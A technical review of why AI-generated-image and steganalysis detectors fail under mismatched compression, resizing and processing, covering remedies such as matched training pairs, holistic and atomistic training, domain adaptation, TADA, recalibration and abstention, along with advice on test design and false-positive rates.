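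Even when both classes are JPEGs, their compression settings can differ. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors on 2,000 faces, half of them generated. In the 500 files whose compression settings they checked, every photograph used one table of JPEG step sizes and every generated face used another. Software could therefore separate the classes by reading only the file headers.

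### Size, crop and subject

Generators produce pictures in a few fixed sizes, while photographs come in many. In GenImage, BigGAN's pictures are 128 pixels a side and Midjourney's are 1,024, while most of the photographs are around 450. A detector that resizes everything to 224 pixels a side therefore rescales the two classes by different amounts. Resizing a wide photograph to a square also squashes it along one axis, which doesn't happen to a square generated picture. Cropping avoids the resampling but leaves a difference in scale, since a 224-pixel crop shows most of a small picture and only a small part of a large one.

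Grommelt and colleagues found that their BigGAN detector recognized most photographs but did worse on those about as small as BigGAN's own pictures. They then trained detectors on photographs between 450 and 550 pixels a side and generated pictures of 512 pixels, all at JPEG quality 96. Average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer, even though the training set was three quarters smaller. But when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on Wukong, which also generates 512-pixel pictures, accuracy fell about 7 points from its earlier level, apparently because the earlier detectors had relied partly on image size.

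Detectors can also learn a shortcut from the training procedure. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, examined an influential 2022 detector by Corvi and colleagues, who trained it on random pieces of each picture, resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The generated pictures were already that size, so their pieces were always enlarged. Many photographs were larger, so some of their pieces were shrunk. The detector learned to associate shrinking with photographs and enlargement with generated pictures. Its scores soon dropped towards "real" when Sundara Rajan and colleagues shrank generated pictures, and rose when they enlarged photographs.

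Their remedy was to run each training photograph through a generator's autoencoder and use the result as the generated example. The two versions share a subject, size and shape, and differ mainly in the autoencoder's traces. On pictures from the generator Playground that had gone through random compression, resizing, blurring and colour changes, the old detector detected 24% and the new one 61%, or 76% when each training batch held both versions of a picture. The new detector also classified slightly more of the processed photographs correctly.

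Training on matched pairs still left one format shortcut. Some training photographs had once been saved as WebP, and the autoencoder did not reproduce the traces of WebP compression, so saving generated pictures as WebP pushed their scores sharply towards "real". Matched pairs can also produce a narrower detector. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) argues that pairs made with a single autoencoder tie the detector to that autoencoder's traces. The detectors of Sundara Rajan and colleagues caught at most 26% of pictures from FLUX, whose autoencoder is very different.

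Differences in subject are harder to remove than differences in format. Guillaro and colleagues trained one detector on pictures generated from written descriptions of photographs, the usual method, and another on autoencoder copies, which match the photographs almost exactly. Balanced accuracy averaged 61.9% for the first and 80.7% for the second, but their AUROCs were 0.935 and 0.946, so the first detector's main weakness was where its scores fell relative to the threshold of 0.5. Copies also match a photograph's size and layout, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from matching the subject.

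Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained a detector on abstract patterns drawn by small graphics programs, paired with autoencoder copies. Without training on any photographs, it caught 98% to 100% of unprocessed generated pictures from six sources. However, it classified only 85% of real photographs correctly, compared with over 99% for detectors trained on natural images. A detector can evidently learn the traces a decoder leaves from abstract images alone, but it needs real photographs to learn what is normal in them.

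Changing the real photographs used for comparison can reverse a detector's test result even when the generator stays the same. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024), the detector DIRE had an AUROC of 0.999 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with photographs from COCO, but 0.376 with photographs from RAISE, a collection of uncompressed images. On DALL-E 3, another detector went from 0.995 with COCO to 0.002 with RAISE, meaning it rated nearly every RAISE photograph as more likely to be generated than nearly every generated picture. Format is a likely cause, but the two sets of photographs also differ in subject and camera, and the generated pictures were made separately to match each set.

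### An audit of training-free scores

Training-free scores can't learn a shortcut from labelled examples, but a lopsided test collection can still distort their results. In their June 2026 audit, Zhou and Wang took 800 photographs and 700 generated pictures from GenImage, with 100 from each of seven generators. They measured AUROC on the original files and again after JPEG compression at qualities 70 and 50.

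One of Zhou and Wang's scores uses a second network, either AlexNet or the larger VGG-16, to measure how different each picture looks from its autoencoder copy. They either resized each picture to 512 pixels on its short side or cropped it at its native resolution. For the last two rows of the table, they first saved every image as a JPEG at quality 95, so the first column in those rows shows results at that quality instead of on the original files.

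| Reconstruction score | Uncompressed or quality 95 | JPEG 70 | JPEG 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, resized | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| AlexNet, native resolution | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| VGG-16, resized | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| VGG-16, native resolution | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.694 |
| AlexNet, resized, all images re-encoded first | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| VGG-16, resized, all images re-encoded first | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 |

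In the first row, compression implausibly appears to help detection. Zhou and Wang attribute this to GenImage's format imbalance, since photographs that are already JPEGs should degrade less when saved again. Re-encoding every image did halve the AlexNet gain, from 0.022 to 0.011, and most of the remaining gain came from BigGAN, where AUROC rose from 0.879 at quality 95 to 0.979 at quality 50.

The table supports only part of that explanation. The VGG-16 score fell as expected after re-encoding, from 0.835 to 0.775, but it had also fallen before re-encoding. The AlexNet score also fell on the original collection when the pictures kept their native resolution. Whether JPEG seemed to help thus depended more on resizing than on format, and re-encoding changed each score's overall result on the uncompressed files by at most 0.01. Re-encoding also doesn't give all the pictures the same history,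 because photographs that started as JPEGs have now been saved twice and the generated pictures once.

Resizing had its largest effect on individual generators. With VGG-16, BigGAN's AUROC was 0.911 when the images were resized and 0.528, close to chance, at native resolution. Midjourney's was higher at native resolution, at 0.989 compared with 0.834 after resizing. The generators' usual image sizes may explain these differences. Enlarging a 128-pixel BigGAN image to 512 pixels makes it smooth, and an autoencoder reproduces smooth images easily, so the score may have reflected the enlargement. Shrinking a 1,024-pixel Midjourney image by half removes fine traces that a native crop keeps.

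Cropping is therefore not a safe default, even though many developers prefer it. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li and colleagues compared cropping with resizing for 11 detectors. Cropping mainly improved accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on generated pictures often stayed the same or fell.

Preprocessing can also fail outright. Singh and colleagues combined five scores from three detectors, and three of the scores depended on the same step for selecting patches of a picture. That step failed on a picture of 4,096 by 3 pixels, so all three scores were missing. The two remaining scores, 0.28 and 0.22, both indicated a real picture, but the combined system, which had not been trained on missing scores, reported a 99.9% probability that the picture was generated. No such failure occurred in 2,080 ordinary images, so this is a risk for edge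 cases.

### Scores that point the wrong way

The other main score in the audit compares a vision model's descriptions of a picture before and after adding noise, on the assumption that the descriptions change less for photographs than for generated images. Zhou and Wang tried four strengths of noise. On their scale, 0.01 is about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, 0.05 is about 13 and 0.3 is about 77.

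| Noise | Mean similarity, photographs | Mean similarity, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AUROC, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AUROC, BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9952 | 0.9948 | 0.534 | 0.967 |
| 0.05 | 0.9465 | 0.9568 | 0.405 | 0.933 |
| 0.3 | 0.3889 | 0.6500 | 0.149 | 0.446 |

With noise at 0.05, pictures from Stable Diffusion and Wukong, a related generator, were less sensitive to the noise than the photographs were, which pushed the AUROC for both generators below 0.5. At 0.3, the AUROC was below 0.5 for six of the seven generators. Zhou and Wang suggest that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder leaves pictures locally smooth, which would make them less sensitive to noise. The format imbalance did not cause the reversal, which remained after re-encoding.

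Reversing the rule wouldn't fix this, because at a noise strength of 0.05 it would raise the AUROC for Stable Diffusion from 0.405 to 0.595 but lower BigGAN's from 0.933 to 0.067. The problem isn't visible in the overall AUROC at that setting, which is 0.69.

The audit compared only 100 generated pictures with 800 photographs, so chance alone can move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.06 in either direction. BigGAN's swing of 0.38 is far too large to be chance, but Wukong's reversal at 0.05 (an AUROC of 0.444) is borderline, and so is the claim that the weakest noise separates Stable Diffusion pictures from photographs. The only processing Zhou and Wang tested was JPEG compression, at two levels. They varied the noise only on uncompressed pictures and used only ImageNet photographs. They set no thresholds, so the audit does not measure false alarms.

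### A shortcut or a lost trace?

When a detector fails on compressed pictures, compression may have destroyed evidence of generation, or the detector may never have used such evidence. Ricker and colleagues distinguish these cases by checking which way the scores move. If evidence was lost, the detector should be less certain, so photographs score higher and generated pictures score lower. If the detector relied on a shortcut, scores for both classes move in the same direction.

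They tested this idea by training three copies of a simple detector on the same photographs and FLUX pictures, compressed differently for each copy. The table shows how far JPEG compression then moved the average score, where 0 means real and 1 means generated.

| Compression in training | Shift for photographs | Shift for generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes, at random qualities | +0.08 | −0.03 |
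| Photographs only | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Generated pictures only | +0.62 | +0.25 |

They then measured six published detectors on uncompressed photographs and matching generated pictures. Under JPEG compression, the average score shifts of five detectors fitted the pattern of lost evidence. The sixth, AIDE, was trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures, and its scores fell by 0.55 for photographs and 0.53 for generated pictures. Its accuracy still rose on average, because it had wrongly rated many of the uncompressed photographs as generated, and compression corrected more of those errors than it caused among the generated pictures.

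When compression shifts the scores of generated pictures, the direction of the shift does not settle whether the detector is biased. A detector might look for a generator's traces and call everything else real. If compression erased those traces, the scores of generated pictures would fall sharply while those of photographs stayed the same. Ricker and colleagues' combined measure adds the two shifts, so it would count this as bias even though the detector had used genuine evidence. The shift for never-compressed photographs is more informative because they have no generator trace to lose.

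Retraining gives a firmer answer if only the compression history changes. In the GenImage experiment, compressing both classes equally in training raised accuracy by 13 points at quality 95, which suggests that the shortcut caused much of the accuracy loss from mild compression. At quality 60, accuracy rose by only 4.5 points, and the retrained detectors were still barely better than guessing. The remaining errors must come from lost traces or from compression much heavier than any in training. Training another detector on both classes at quality 60 would separate these two causes, because its remaining errors could not come from a mismatch between training and test compression.

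Some researchers run such checks on their own detectors. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) first trained its detector on JPEG photographs and PNG fakes, then retrained it with PNGs for both classes. Performance held up on PNG, JPEG 95 and JPEG 75 versions of the test images. This is good evidence against a simple format shortcut, though photographs released as PNGs may previously have been saved as JPEGs. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saved all its images through the same JPEG routine with identical step sizes, so that file format differences could not explain its results.

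Without such a check, the cause can remain unknown. The best of Singh and colleagues' detectors, a version of AIDE, had an AUROC of 0.996 on the faces and 0.456 on 80 screenshots. The real faces were more heavily compressed than the generated ones, which would favour any detector that treats compression as a sign of authenticity, and taking a screenshot removes that difference. But the screenshots also differ from the faces in subject and generator, and 80 images are too few to distinguish 0.456 from chance. Singh and colleagues suggest re-encoding both classes of faces identically and scoring them again, which would help identify the cause, but acknowledge that they have not done so.

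## Training and adaptation against unknown processing

Compressing both classes equally removes one false clue, but it does not prepare a detector for processing its developers never saw. Steganalysts have several ways to reduce regret, the extra error that comes from training on the wrong source. They can train on the suspect's own processing pipeline, choose among specialized detectors, train one detector on a broad mixture of sources, adjust the data so that old and new images look alike, or imitate the unknown pipeline.

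### Knowing the source, or picking from a pool

An analyst who knows which camera, software and settings a suspect used can process other photographs in the same way, hide messages in copies of them and train a detector on the pairs. The regret is then zero by definition. In their 2024 review, Mallet and colleagues point out that analysts rarely have this knowledge, because the suspect would have to publish it, leak it or give it up under pressure. A close guess may not be enough, since Giboulot and colleagues found that even a slightly wrong JPEG quality can seriously impair detection. A social platform is better placed, because it knows how it resizes and compresses uploads, though not what users did to the files beforehand.

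In the atomistic approach, the analyst trains one detector for each likely source, plus a *selector* that estimates which source a new image came from. The analyst then uses the detector for that source. If the likely sources include the right one and the selector picks it, this works as well as training on the known source.

The selector's mistakes add to those of the detectors. Suppose the right detector has an error rate of 5% and a wrong one 35%. If the selector picks the right detector nine times out of ten, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35%, or 8%. If the image's source is missing from the pool, every detector is a wrong one. A larger pool takes longer to train and makes the selector's task harder.

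The 2023 experiment by Abecidan and colleagues shows how much the method of choosing a source matters. Eight well-chosen sources covered all 1,000 pipelines with a regret below 5 points, provided that the analyst always picked the best of the eight. When a classifier assigned each image to one of them, regret exceeded 5 points on 8.7% of targets. Picking by chordal distance did better, but that method had a much larger pool to choose from and needs a batch of images. With 500 target images, its regret exceeded 5 points on at most 2% of targets, but that share reached 4.6% with 100 images and between 24% and 45% with ten.

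### Training on a mixture

In holistic training, the analyst gathers images from many sources, hides messages in copies and trains one detector on the whole mixture. There is no selector that could choose the wrong detector, but the single detector usually does slightly worse on each source than one trained only on that source, and it can still fail on a source unlike any in the mixture. The method needs a large data set, and its success depends heavily on which sources that set includes.

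Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022), in *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*, looked for a way to choose them. They developed raw photographs from one camera model with 243 pipelines, trained a simple detector on each and computed the regret for every pairing. They then set a maximum acceptable regret and followed four steps:

1. For each pipeline, list the pipelines on which a detector trained on it stays within the maximum.
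2. Keep the pipeline with the longest list.
3. Delete everything on that list from the other lists.
4. Repeat until every pipeline is covered.

Suppose that training on pipeline A covers A, B and C, training on D covers C, D and E, and training on B, C or E covers only that pipeline. The procedure then keeps A and D. In the real experiment, with a maximum of 10 points, the procedure kept five pipelines, two of which covered 94% of the 243. With a maximum of 2 points, it kept 26.

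The researchers next trained a neural network on the selected pipelines, leaving out any that covered fewer than ten others because these unusual pipelines harmed training. The table compares the network's regret, in points, with that of networks trained on larger collections. The Flickr photographs are the most realistic test, because the researchers did not know how the owners had processed them.

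| Training images | Tested on the 243 pipelines | On ALASKA | On BOSS and BOWS-2 | On Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 from all 243 pipelines | 0 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 64,000 from ALASKA | 1 | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| 64,000 from BOSS and BOWS-2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 11,000 from selected pipelines (maximum of 8 points) | 3 | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Same number of random pipelines | 3 | 5 | 7 | 17 |

On Flickr, training on the selected images worked much better than training on collections almost six times as large. This may be because similar pipelines produce most of the images in an unselected mixture, so learning the rarer kinds of noise does little to reduce the training loss. ALASKA's images come from 479 cameras, which suggests that variety in cameras and scenes does not replace variety in processing.

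The selection did worse than random pipelines on BOSS and BOWS-2, partly because the researchers had started from high-ISO photographs, which are noisy, while those collections contain mostly low-ISO ones. On Flickr, the regret was 18, 15, 18, 10 and 13 points when the maximum acceptable regret was set to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. An analyst without labelled Flickr images could not have known that 8 was the best setting.

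### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation starts with labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from the target source. The analyst transforms one set's features to match the other's statistically, then trains a detector on the matched features. A simple version equalizes the two sets' average features, while more elaborate versions train a network to extract features that cannot be used to tell which set an image came from.

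The method can fail when the analyst does not know how many target images contain messages. Suppose a feature is 0 for covers and 1 for stego files in the training data. Half of the training files are stego files, so the average is 0.5. In the target, the feature is 3 for covers and 4 for stego files. If half of the target images contain messages, their average is 3.5, and subtracting 3 matches the training average and aligns the two sets. If the suspect is innocent and every image is a cover, the average is 3. The analyst then subtracts 2.5, which puts every image at 0.5, on the boundary between the classes.

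*Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* tested two adaptation methods on eight targets. The method that matches how the features vary together gave 50% accuracy on all eight, the same as guessing. The method that aligns the main directions of variation raised accuracy from 54% to 66% on one Flickr user's photographs but lowered it from 64% to 51% on another's, even when tuned for the best result on the test images.

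Mallet and colleagues pooled results from eight studies to compare the remedies. Holistic training did best overall, followed by the atomistic approach and domain adaptation. Most atomistic results had a relative regret of up to 1, meaning the error was at most twice that of a detector trained on the right source. The atomistic approach beat holistic training only when the pool contained every test source. This ranking is rough, because the studies used different detectors and data, and a few reported lower errors with a mismatch than without one. Domain adaptation has become the most popular approach in recent research, despite ranking below holistic training.

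### Imitating the unknown pipeline

If no source in the pool resembles the target, an analyst can try to build one that does. Abecidan and colleagues (2023) had a search program develop raw photographs repeatedly, changing the settings to reduce the chordal distance to the target images. Of 30,000 pairings that began with more than 20 points of regret, 88% ended at 5 points or less. However, the targets came from the same family of operations that the program could search.

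A newer method, TADA (Target Alignment through Data Adaptation), does not need a list of candidate operations. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, give the analyst 500 unlabelled target images and make four assumptions:

- All the target images went through the same pipeline.
- They share one JPEG quantization table, the list of 64 step sizes, which anyone can read from the files.
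- They are greyscale.
- The analyst knows the hiding scheme and how much data it hides.

TADA then works as follows:

1. Take 500 raw photographs, fill in their missing colours with a standard algorithm and cut a fairly uniform piece from each.
2. Pass the pieces through a small adjustable filter.
3. Compress them as JPEGs with the target's quantization table.
4. Extract the noise residuals from these images and from the target images.
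5. Measure how much the two sets of residuals differ, adjust the filter to reduce the difference and return to step 2.
6. When the filter stops improving, use it to develop a training set, hide messages in copies and train a detector.

The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its eight neighbours. The centre has weight *a*, the four pixels beside, above and below it have weight *c*, and the four corners have weight *b*, with *a* + 4(*b* + *c*) = 1. This constraint keeps flat areas at the same brightness and leaves only two numbers to learn. If a pixel of brightness 110 is surrounded by pixels of 100, weights of *a* = 0.25, *c* = 0.125 and *b* = 0.0625 lower it to 102.5, as denoising would. Weights of *a* = 2, *c* = −0.25 and *b* = 0 raise it to 120, as sharpening would.

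The training procedure minimizes a sum of three terms:

L = λ‖Cov(S) − Cov(T)‖² + μW(S, T) + γR

S and T are the residuals of the imitation and the target, and λ, μ and γ are the weights of the terms. The first term compares covariances, which measure how strong the noise is at each position and how the noise at different positions varies together. Denoising tends to make neighbouring noise values rise and fall together, while sharpening pushes them in opposite directions. Matching correlations alone would not be enough, because if the noise in one image has the same pattern as in another but is three times as strong, the correlations are identical while the covariances differ by a factor of nine.

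The term W is the *earth mover's distance*, the average distance by which one set of values must move to match the other. It reflects differences that covariance does not. For example, adding 2 to every residual leaves the covariance unchanged but gives a distance of 2. The realism term R penalizes the imitation for differing greatly from the original photographs. Without it, the other two terms can lead to filters that produce overexposed or otherwise implausible images.

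Hidden messages in the target images could distort the comparison, so Abecidan and colleagues measure covariances only in patches that vary enough to reveal the filter but where the known hiding scheme would rarely change anything. Without this precaution, TADA did not reliably find a suitable filter when some or all of the real-world target images contained messages.

A controlled test of TADA used photographs processed with a known 3-by-3 filter, with a message hidden in every target image. Detectors trained on photographs that matched the targets only in JPEG settings had a regret of 50 points for a denoising filter and 27 for a sharpening filter. With TADA, the regrets were 2 and 0. The filters TADA found had the right form but not the exact weights. For example, its sharpening filter had a centre weight of 2.26 instead of 2.

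A harder test used photographs with unknown editing steps from three Flickr users, each with a different camera. Here TADA used a 5-by-5 filter and also learned how to convert colour to grey. Every method trained the same simple kind of detector on 1,000 pairs of cover and stego files. The table gives regret in points, except in the first row. The ranges for TADA cover target sets in which none, half or all of the images contain messages.

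| Training source | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (matched error) | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Matching JPEG settings only | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Holistic mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Atomistic, classifier as selector | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| Atomistic, chordal distance as selector | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| TADA | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

The atomistic classifier matched the ideal detector on the Nikon photographs, presumably because the pool contained a similar pipeline, but did poorly on the others. Chordal distance, which had worked very well in the laboratory, was the worst selector here, although it now had only eight sources to choose from. TADA was the most consistent method, but its detector still had an error of at least 25% on the Canon photographs.

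The hidden messages were also large, which makes detection easier. In the 2024 preprint, with messages half the size and an earlier version of TADA, accuracy was 68–74% on the Sony photographs, 62% on the Nikon and 53–56% on the Canon. Training on the targets gave 92%, 79% and 81%, respectively. The researchers suspected that the Canon owner had used more than one pipeline, which would violate TADA's first assumption. They suggest sorting a mixed set of photographs into groups by noise pattern and running TADA on each group.

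A single filter also cannot reproduce resizing or strongly non-linear editing, so TADA in this form could not imitate a platform that shrinks uploaded images. For AI detection, a developer would have to apply the imitated processing to both photographs and generated images, because platforms process both.

*Bridging the Gap* (Montibeller, 2025) imitates social networks' processing of video more directly. Its method estimates a network's compression and resizing settings from a small set of uploaded videos, then applies them locally to a large collection. Detectors fine-tuned on these imitations performed about as well as detectors fine-tuned on videos actually processed by the networks. Each estimate covers only one network, and a developer would have to repeat it whenever that network changed its settings.

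### The same remedies on generated images

In 2025, Mallet and colleagues tested three remedies on the generated images whose processing had caused such large losses: holistic training, atomistic training, and a *weighted* atomistic version. The weighted version runs every detector and averages their scores, weighting each by the selector's probability for its source. If the selector gives three sources probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their detectors score an image at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the combined score is 0.54 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.68. The table shows error rates for the generator Kandinsky 2.2.

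| Processing | Trained on unprocessed images | Holistic | Atomistic | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27% | 0.94% | 0.94% | 0.94% |
| Enlarging by 10% | 4.08% | 1.43% | 1.54% | 1.12% |
| Shrinking by 10% | 6.15% | 1.60% | 1.84% | 1.31% |
| Denoising | 12.39% | 1.86% | 1.50% | 1.68% |
| Denoising, then sharpening | 16.86% | 2.72% | 1.80% | 1.68% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 16.29% | 2.44% | 2.44% | 1.42% |
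| JPEG, quality 60 | 27.98% | 3.59% | 4.32% | 3.32% |

All three methods removed most of the error, and the weighted one was usually the best. Mallet and colleagues caution that the methods did this by eliminating the mismatch, since the training data now included every kind of processing in the test. Training on varied sources helped slightly with unfamiliar ones, but the mismatch generally remained when a source was completely absent from training. The researchers give no figures for that case and call the problem largely open.

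The earlier cautions about thresholds and unprocessed photographs apply here too. Some of the improvement may come from detectors that recognize the processing itself, and such a detector would flag a compressed photograph as machine-generated.

### Random processing during training, and new thresholds

Developers of AI detectors often apply random compression, blur and resizing to their training images instead of collecting images from separate sources. This *data augmentation* is a form of holistic training in which software simulates the sources. Photographs and generated images need the same processing, or the detector can learn a new format shortcut.

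Augmentation can make a detector worse on clean images. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trains a detector on pairs of clean and degraded copies, so that it learns to treat both alike. Accuracy on degraded images rose from 64.0% to 73.1%, while accuracy on clean ones fell from 86.2% to 85.3%, so the method raises overall accuracy if more than about 9% of the images a detector receives are degraded. Accuracy rose by 16 to 18 points for JPEG compression, 4 to 10 for resizing and 2 to 8 for blur.

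The loss of accuracy can be larger with stronger processing. In *SPECTRA-Net* (2026), training with increasingly heavy blur and compression improved results on degraded images but eventually lowered accuracy on pristine ones by 4 to 5 points. On another collection, Chameleon, the heaviest processing gave the best overall accuracy, 90.0%, and raised accuracy on real images from 92.3% to 94.3%. On a third, WildRF, the detector trained with fairly heavy processing caught 95–97% of generated images but produced more false alarms. A developer therefore has to measure the effect on the kind of content the detector will be used on.

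Augmentation helps least with processing that developers did not simulate. In the JPEG AI tests, it reduced false alarms but did not eliminate them. Training can still transfer partly to unfamiliar damage, as the winners of the NTIRE 2026 challenge showed. In *AIGI-26* (2026), resistance again varied by operation. The detector MAFDNet had the highest accuracy under mild and moderate JPEG compression, but blur with a standard deviation of one pixel cut its accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and at two pixels it was close to guessing.

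Sometimes processing shifts a detector's scores without mixing the two classes, as in the invented grammar-correction example, and a new threshold is enough. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) presents a way to adjust a detector's decision boundary to new material without retraining the detector or using its training data. This takes much less work than retraining, but it can't restore evidence that compression has erased. As in domain adaptation, it can also be unclear why scores have changed when the data is unlabelled. If the average score in a batch rises, the cause may be new processing or a larger share of generated images, and only new processing calls for a new threshold.

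### Refusing to decide

A detector can also decline to give a verdict and leave the item for a person to examine, an approach called *selective classification*. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) observes that the few studies of this approach under distribution shift have concentrated on changes in meaning, such as unfamiliar categories of object. They have neglected cases, such as benign transformations, in which the input changes but the correct label does not.

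Steganalysts can detect some unreliable verdicts by hiding an extra message in the image under test. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019), in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, train one classifier to separate covers from stego files and another to separate stego files from files with two messages. They then add a random message to a copy of each test image. If the first classifier labels the original a cover, the second should detect one message in the copy, and if the first labels the original a stego file, the second should detect two. The first should also label every copy a stego file, and the second should never detect two messages in an original. If any of these checks fails, the method leaves the image unclassified.

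The number of contradictions also gives an estimate of the error without labels. A classifier that is guessing is right about half the time, so the error should be roughly half the share of contradictory images. In a test with matching sources, 482 of 1,000 images gave contradictions, which predicts an error of 24.1%. The true error was 24.4%. When the training images came from BOSS and the test images from BOWS-2, the predicted error was 43.7% and the true error was 45.3%. The estimate is less accurate when the analyst is wrong about how much data the scheme hides.

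The method is better at warning about a whole batch than at identifying trustworthy verdicts within it. In the matched test, refusing the contradictory images reduced the error on the rest from 24% to 16%, but the method refused almost half of all the images. In the BOWS-2 test, it refused 873 of 1,000 images, and 71% of its verdicts on the remaining 127 were wrong. When all 500 test images from BOWS-2 were innocent, it refused 395 and wrongly flagged 89 of the other 105. An analyst who saw the high predicted error should therefore discard every verdict in the batch. A neural network did better. In nine combinations of training and test collections, refusing images reduced its error from 25–39% to 11–30%, but the method refused 53–82% of the images.

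AI detectors have no exact equivalent of this test, because nobody can add an unknown generator's trace to an image a second time. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) instead rejects images on which the detector's uncertainty is high. The researchers set the cut-off on Stable Diffusion images and tested it on five other generators, so the experiment covers new generators but not new processing. Stricter cut-offs rejected more of the wrong predictions but also more of the correct ones. The researchers are willing to reject many correctly identified AI images if that stops others from passing as real. A school or journal would care more about rejecting doubtful accusations.

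## Tests that reveal the failure before deployment

Retraining a detector, changing its threshold or letting it abstain can help only if the developer knows that processing the content has made the detector less accurate. The standard test, which randomly splits one data set into training and test parts, cannot reveal this.

Both parts of the split went through the same processing, so the test measures only the matched error. Collecting more pictures in the same way, or repeating the split ten times and averaging, gives a more precise estimate of that error.

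A detector's score on the kind of text it was trained on can be a very poor guide to its performance elsewhere. When Shen and colleagues trained and tested a RoBERTa classifier on peer reviews, it caught 99.9% of machine-written texts at a 1% false-positive rate. On MAGE, a collection of ten kinds of text, the same classifier caught 3.4%.

Testing on a separate data set is better, but data sets can be related. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) gives the example of Celeb-DF, a collection of face-swap videos with three versions. A detector trained on two versions and tested on the third still sees data similar to its training data, so the researchers hold out all three versions together.

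### Two kinds of damage

Processing can make the scores of human-made and machine-made items overlap, which destroys evidence. It can also move both sets of scores past a fixed threshold, which leaves the evidence intact but puts the threshold in the wrong place.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for human-made items and 3 for machine-made ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of the human-made items and 75% of the machine-made ones. The table uses this threshold throughout and varies only the two means.

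| Effect of processing | Human mean | Machine mean | Human items flagged | Machine items caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Both rise by 1 | 1 | 4 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Both fall by 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| Machine scores fall by 2 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 9% | 0.76 |
| The two means converge | 1 | 2 | 9% | 37% | 0.76 |

When both means rise by 1, moving the threshold to 3.33 restores the original performance. No threshold can do this when the means are only 1 apart, because catching 75% of the machine-made items would also flag 37% of the human-made ones.

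AUROC is the same in the first three rows because the ranking has not changed. *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World* (2025) gives an extreme example where every fake scores 0.9 and every real item 0.8. The AUROC is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag everything. The equal error rate also depends only on the ranking, so it is 6.7% in all of the first three rows.

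A detector can have both overlapping scores and a misplaced threshold. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took a speech detector with an equal error rate of 0.21% on the ASVspoof 2019 collection, kept its threshold, and tested it on the online clips of In-the-Wild. It rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and accepted 0.3% of the fakes, for an average error of 39.5%. A threshold that balanced the two errors on these clips would have given 11.2%, so overlap accounts for about 11 points of the error and the misplaced threshold for the other 28. Codecs may explain only part of this error, since the clips also differ from ASVspoof in their speakers and generators.

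### What a false-positive rate of 9% means

Suppose a school checks 2,000 essays a term, of which 100 are machine-written. At the original threshold, the detector in the model flags 19 of the 1,900 human essays and 75 of the machine-written ones, so a fifth of the flags are wrong. If a grammar tool then raises every score by 1, the detector flags 174 human essays and 95 machine-written ones, and nearly two thirds of the flags are wrong.

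If errors are independent, a student who writes 20 essays without AI has an 18% chance of at least one false flag at a 1% false-positive rate, and an 85% chance at 9%. If the detector keeps misjudging the same people's style, fewer students get a false flag, but those students get several.

A larger share of flags is wrong on a platform where generated content is rare. Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads a day and 1% are generated. Before the shift, the detector would correctly flag 75,000 generated uploads and wrongly flag 99,000 human-made ones. After the shift, it would correctly flag 95,000 and wrongly flag about 909,000, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong. At one minute each, reviewing a day's false flags after the shift would take about 1,900 people working eight hours.

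An overall false-positive rate can hide the problem. If only a tenth of the students use the grammar tool and their false-positive rate is 9%, the school's overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.8%.

### Preparing the test items

The real and generated images in a test should have the same encoding history. Otherwise the detector may tell them apart by file format, as the retraining experiments on GenImage showed. Saving every image again in one format is easy, but the former JPEGs will still have been saved one more time than the others. Photographs that have never been compressed avoid this problem, but they are scarce and don't represent the pictures people usually share.

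The testers' own software can also cause errors. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), after the researchers passed real photographs and other files through their own re-encoder, a detector labelled them all as fake. Testers should record which encoder and settings they used, and check that the encoder matches the one used on content in practice.

Next, the tester applies each transformation to both classes, as Shill and Nandi did with text. If a transformation raises all scores by 1 in the bell-curve model, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 9%, yet the one-sided AUROC improves from 0.983 to 0.998. The two-sided AUROC stays at 0.983.

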